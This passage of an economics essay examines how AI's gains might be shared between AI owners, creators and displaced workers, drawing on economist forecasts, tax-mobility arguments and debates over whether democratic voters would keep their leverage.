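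The owner of a leading AI model may earn the most durable rent, because competitors cannot easily copy the model. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes for illustration that owners take a quarter of the value added by AI-run office work. Without this markup, competition in the simulation erodes the surplus and leaves little to tax. But a company can book its income from the markup in another country, regardless of where its servers are.

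Governments may also have to wait before there is much rent to collect. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a single company that controls AI. When firms first adopt its product, taxing away all its profits would not raise enough to compensate the workers who lose. The profits become large enough only after AI is far more productive. This fits OpenAI and Anthropic, which have displaced some workers and are still making operating losses.

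Old books and pictures are not among these scarce things, because AI companies already hold copies. In such an economy, creators could earn rent from new work that models still need, or from customers who want something made by a person.

### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with excellent forecasting records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked for forecasts of the US economy, first in general and then on the assumption of rapid progress, in which AI by 2030 surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. These are the economists' median answers:

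| US measure | Recent level | Expected in 2050 | Expected in 2050 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |
| Economic growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

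Even with rapid progress, the economists expect far less than the 18% growth in Korinek and Suh's simulation. They mention shortages of chips and power, an ageing population, and the decades firms took to make good use of electricity and computers. The AI experts expect the labour share to be lower in the rapid case, at 40%.

The forecasts imply that workers would gain from rapid AI progress but get a small part of the total gain. Karger and colleagues calculate that the economy would produce $54.7 trillion in 2050 with rapid progress and $43.7 trillion on the general forecast. Multiplying by the labour shares gives labour income of about $24.6 trillion and $21.9 trillion respectively. Workers would therefore get about $2.8 trillion of the extra $11 trillion, or a quarter. The median household's income would be only 7% higher, while the economy would be 25% larger.

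There are two reasons to treat the medians with caution. Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, and AI has improved a great deal since they answered. They also disagree widely about what rapid progress would do to the economy. For the rapid case in 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives typical ranges of 1% to 7% for annual growth and 45.5% to 61% for the share of adults in the labour force. Karger and colleagues find that most of the disagreement about 2050 concerns the economic effects of very capable AI rather than how fast it will arrive.

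### Six points of comparison

| | Creators | People whose work AI could replace | Creators' results are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal title | Copyright in each work | None in the way they do their jobs | Too hopeful |
| Organisation | Publishers, labels, collecting societies | About 6% of US private-sector workers have a union | Too hopeful |
| Ability to withhold | Only new works | All their work, until AI can do it | Too gloomy at first, too hopeful later |
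| Voters affected | About 1% of the EU's workers | Possibly most adults | Too gloomy |
| Size of the sums | Perhaps $1 billion a year | Trillions of dollars a year | Too gloomy about what people could get |
| Firms' freedom to move | They can train abroad | They can invest and book profits abroad | Too hopeful about taxing profits |

In *Generalized Disruption*, Beraja and Yuchtman (2025) place training data among many inputs whose ownership hardly mattered until AI made them valuable, such as genetic data, athletes' movements and the low-altitude airspace that delivery drones use. They expect lawsuits and politics to decide who gets the rents. An individual usually has a weaker claim to these inputs than a novelist has to her novel. Companies that test people's DNA, for instance, typically claim ownership of the combined data. Governments are better placed because they already auction radio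 spectrum and could do the same with airspace. Creators' results in the training data dispute therefore overstate what workers can expect if they must claim payment as owners, but not what the public can expect if it can charge for access.

The comparison of organisations also needs some qualification. Generative AI threatens well-paid office workers more than factory robots did, and Beraja and Yuchtman think these workers' greater political influence could produce more pressure for help, although the economic case for helping them is weaker. The law also reserves much of the work of doctors and lawyers for people with a licence, whereas employers can replace customer-service agents without anyone's permission.

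Workers who still do something essential can bargain by refusing to work, an option writers lack once their books have been copied. Restrepo expects workers in the last unautomated tasks to earn large premiums until AI can do those tasks too, when their pay would drop suddenly. The musicians of the 1940s won their fund during a similar period, when record companies still had no substitute for them. If workers wait until AI can do everything, they will be in a weaker position than creators are now, because today's models may still need new human works. Workers could also have less time than they expect, since all wages in Korinek and Suh's model fall while almost a fifth of tasks still need people.

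A tax that collected 5% of the $54.7 trillion economy would raise $2.7 trillion, or about $7,800 for each of 350 million Americans, whereas a 5% levy on two AI companies' European revenue would pay each creator $288. The larger sum would give voters more reason to fight for the tax, but it would also give the companies more reason to oppose it, and they would have far more money to do so.

Trammell and Patel expect faster growth to make companies more mobile. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of machinery in two countries, and when one raises its tax, she puts all her new investment in the other. If the machines earn 5% a year and she reinvests everything, the low-tax country will have twice as much of her machinery as the other after about eight years. If they earn 100%, this takes less than a year. Robots that need no local workers could also go almost anywhere with land and power.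 This would make taxes on profits and equipment harder to collect. A charge on sales to local customers, like Australia's news levy, would remain about as hard to escape as it is now.

### A favoured few or a displaced majority

Creators have property rights, lawyers and some of the most famous people in the world on their side, yet AI companies probably pay them only about 1% of revenue. We would therefore expect workers without these advantages, such as call-centre staff, to get less. This inference is strong for what people can win through contracts and lawsuits, because most workers would be in a worse position there than a novelist.

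The comparison is much weaker for elections. Creators are a small group, so a politician can disappoint them and still win. If most adults lost their earnings, no party could win without offering them something. Trammell and Patel add that redistribution should become easier in one respect, as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn partly to reward effort, and that reason disappears when machines do the work. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

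But displaced workers may remain a minority for a long time. In the rapid case, Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI by 2050, equal to about 4% of American adults today. AI would also reach different occupations at different times. In one of Korinek and Suh's extensions, machines overtake workers in order of skill, and the shrinking group at the top earns more and more. So at any given time, many voters might still be doing well and see little reason to pay to support those who have lost work. Workers displaced by imports were in this position, and the programme for them reached few and eventually closed.

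Public support does not automatically become law either, at least not quickly. In the survey, 57% of the public favoured a federal job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists, and 55% favoured a tax on AI's heavy electricity use to fund cheques to consumers, compared with 31% of economists. The median economist gave the job guarantee less than a 1% chance of becoming law by the end of 2026. That forecast covered only one year, and several respondents thought rapid progress would make such policies inevitable later.

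The majority also needs a government that can tax the companies profiting from AI. Filipino call-centre workers could elect any government they liked, but it could not tax an American company's worldwide profits. Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones once machines can replace cheap labour. They think redistribution between countries would then be more valuable than ever, but less realistic than redistribution within them.

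How creators have fared in the dispute over training data therefore seems too hopeful a guide for people outside the countries where AI companies have their owners and customers. Inside a rich democracy, it is probably a fair guide while AI displaces a few occupations at a time, but too gloomy if AI displaces people in most occupations at once.

### Would votes still count?

The hopeful inference assumes that a majority can still make a government act. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine question this in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays that compares AI with oil. A government that depends on taxes from its people's work has a reason to educate them, keep them healthy and listen to them, whereas one funded by oil can neglect them, and some do. Drago and Laine argue that if AI produced most income, governments and companies would have less reason to invest in people.

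In the United States, income and payroll taxes on individuals, most of which come from wages, supplied more than four fifths of federal revenue in 2024. If labour's share of income fell far enough, the government would depend on a few AI companies and their shareholders for revenue instead. A company's threat to leave would then be much more serious than Anthropic's talk of a US$15 billion investment was in Australia.

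*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a similar loss that nobody plans. Employers replace workers because AI is cheaper, ministries replace officials because AI is faster, and people get more of their news and company from AI. Each decision may be reasonable, but economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to run them, and every replacement reduces that need. People could keep the right to vote but have less and less influence over what happens after an election.

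Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to obey, and some have refused. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials. Existing surveillance systems provide some evidence of how AI affects governments' control of their citizens. Beraja and Yuchtman cite earlier research finding that Chinese police bought facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that the purchases made further unrest less likely. Autocracies and weak democracies also imported Chinese systems in years when they had unrest at home. San Francisco, by contrast, banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, so the effect depends on who controls the government when the technology arrives.

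Trammell and Patel accept that production would no longer need people, but doubt that people would lose power as a result. They argue that the ability to cause great damage also gives people power, and that AI may give this ability to more people, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. They suggest that a society could, with some imagination, arrange things so that many people kept enough power to demand a say. This is the weakest part of their essay, because they do not explain how anyone could spread the power to disrupt a state without also spreading the power to kill large numbers of people. They also concede that a robot army would make revolts easier to suppress.

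Pensioners are a better counterexample. The United States pays about $1.5 trillion a year in Social Security, mostly to retired people whose labour the economy no longer needs, and politicians are afraid to cut it. Votes can evidently protect the income of people who don't work. But pensioners earned their claims while they were working, and today's workers accept the cost because they expect pensions too. Someone who never had a job could make neither argument.

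Drago and Laine's argument relies on a comparison with oil that researchers dispute. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) re-examined their data and found that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took over profits that foreign companies had been keeping. If Andersen and Ross are right, public ownership of AI could also weaken democracy, because a government that lived on the income from its AI shares would need its citizens' taxes less. Sending dividends directly to citizens would reduce this risk only if politicians could not easily cut them, and politicians in Alaska have cut the state's oil dividend.

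Trammell and Patel therefore want to redistribute ownership of capital as well as the income from it, for example by taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones. People who own shares do not depend on the government to renew their income in each year's budget. But most people would need to acquire shares while they still had the votes and economic importance to insist on it, and a government could still tax or seize the shares later.

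Creators provide some early evidence about the loss of leverage. They lost much of their market power once AI companies had copied their works, but they still got the British and Australian exceptions dropped. Their political influence outlasted their economic leverage, at least for a few years, in two well-established democracies. However, both governments depend on taxes from ordinary people's work. The loss-of-leverage argument is about governments that no longer depend on those taxes, and AI has not yet brought any country to that point.
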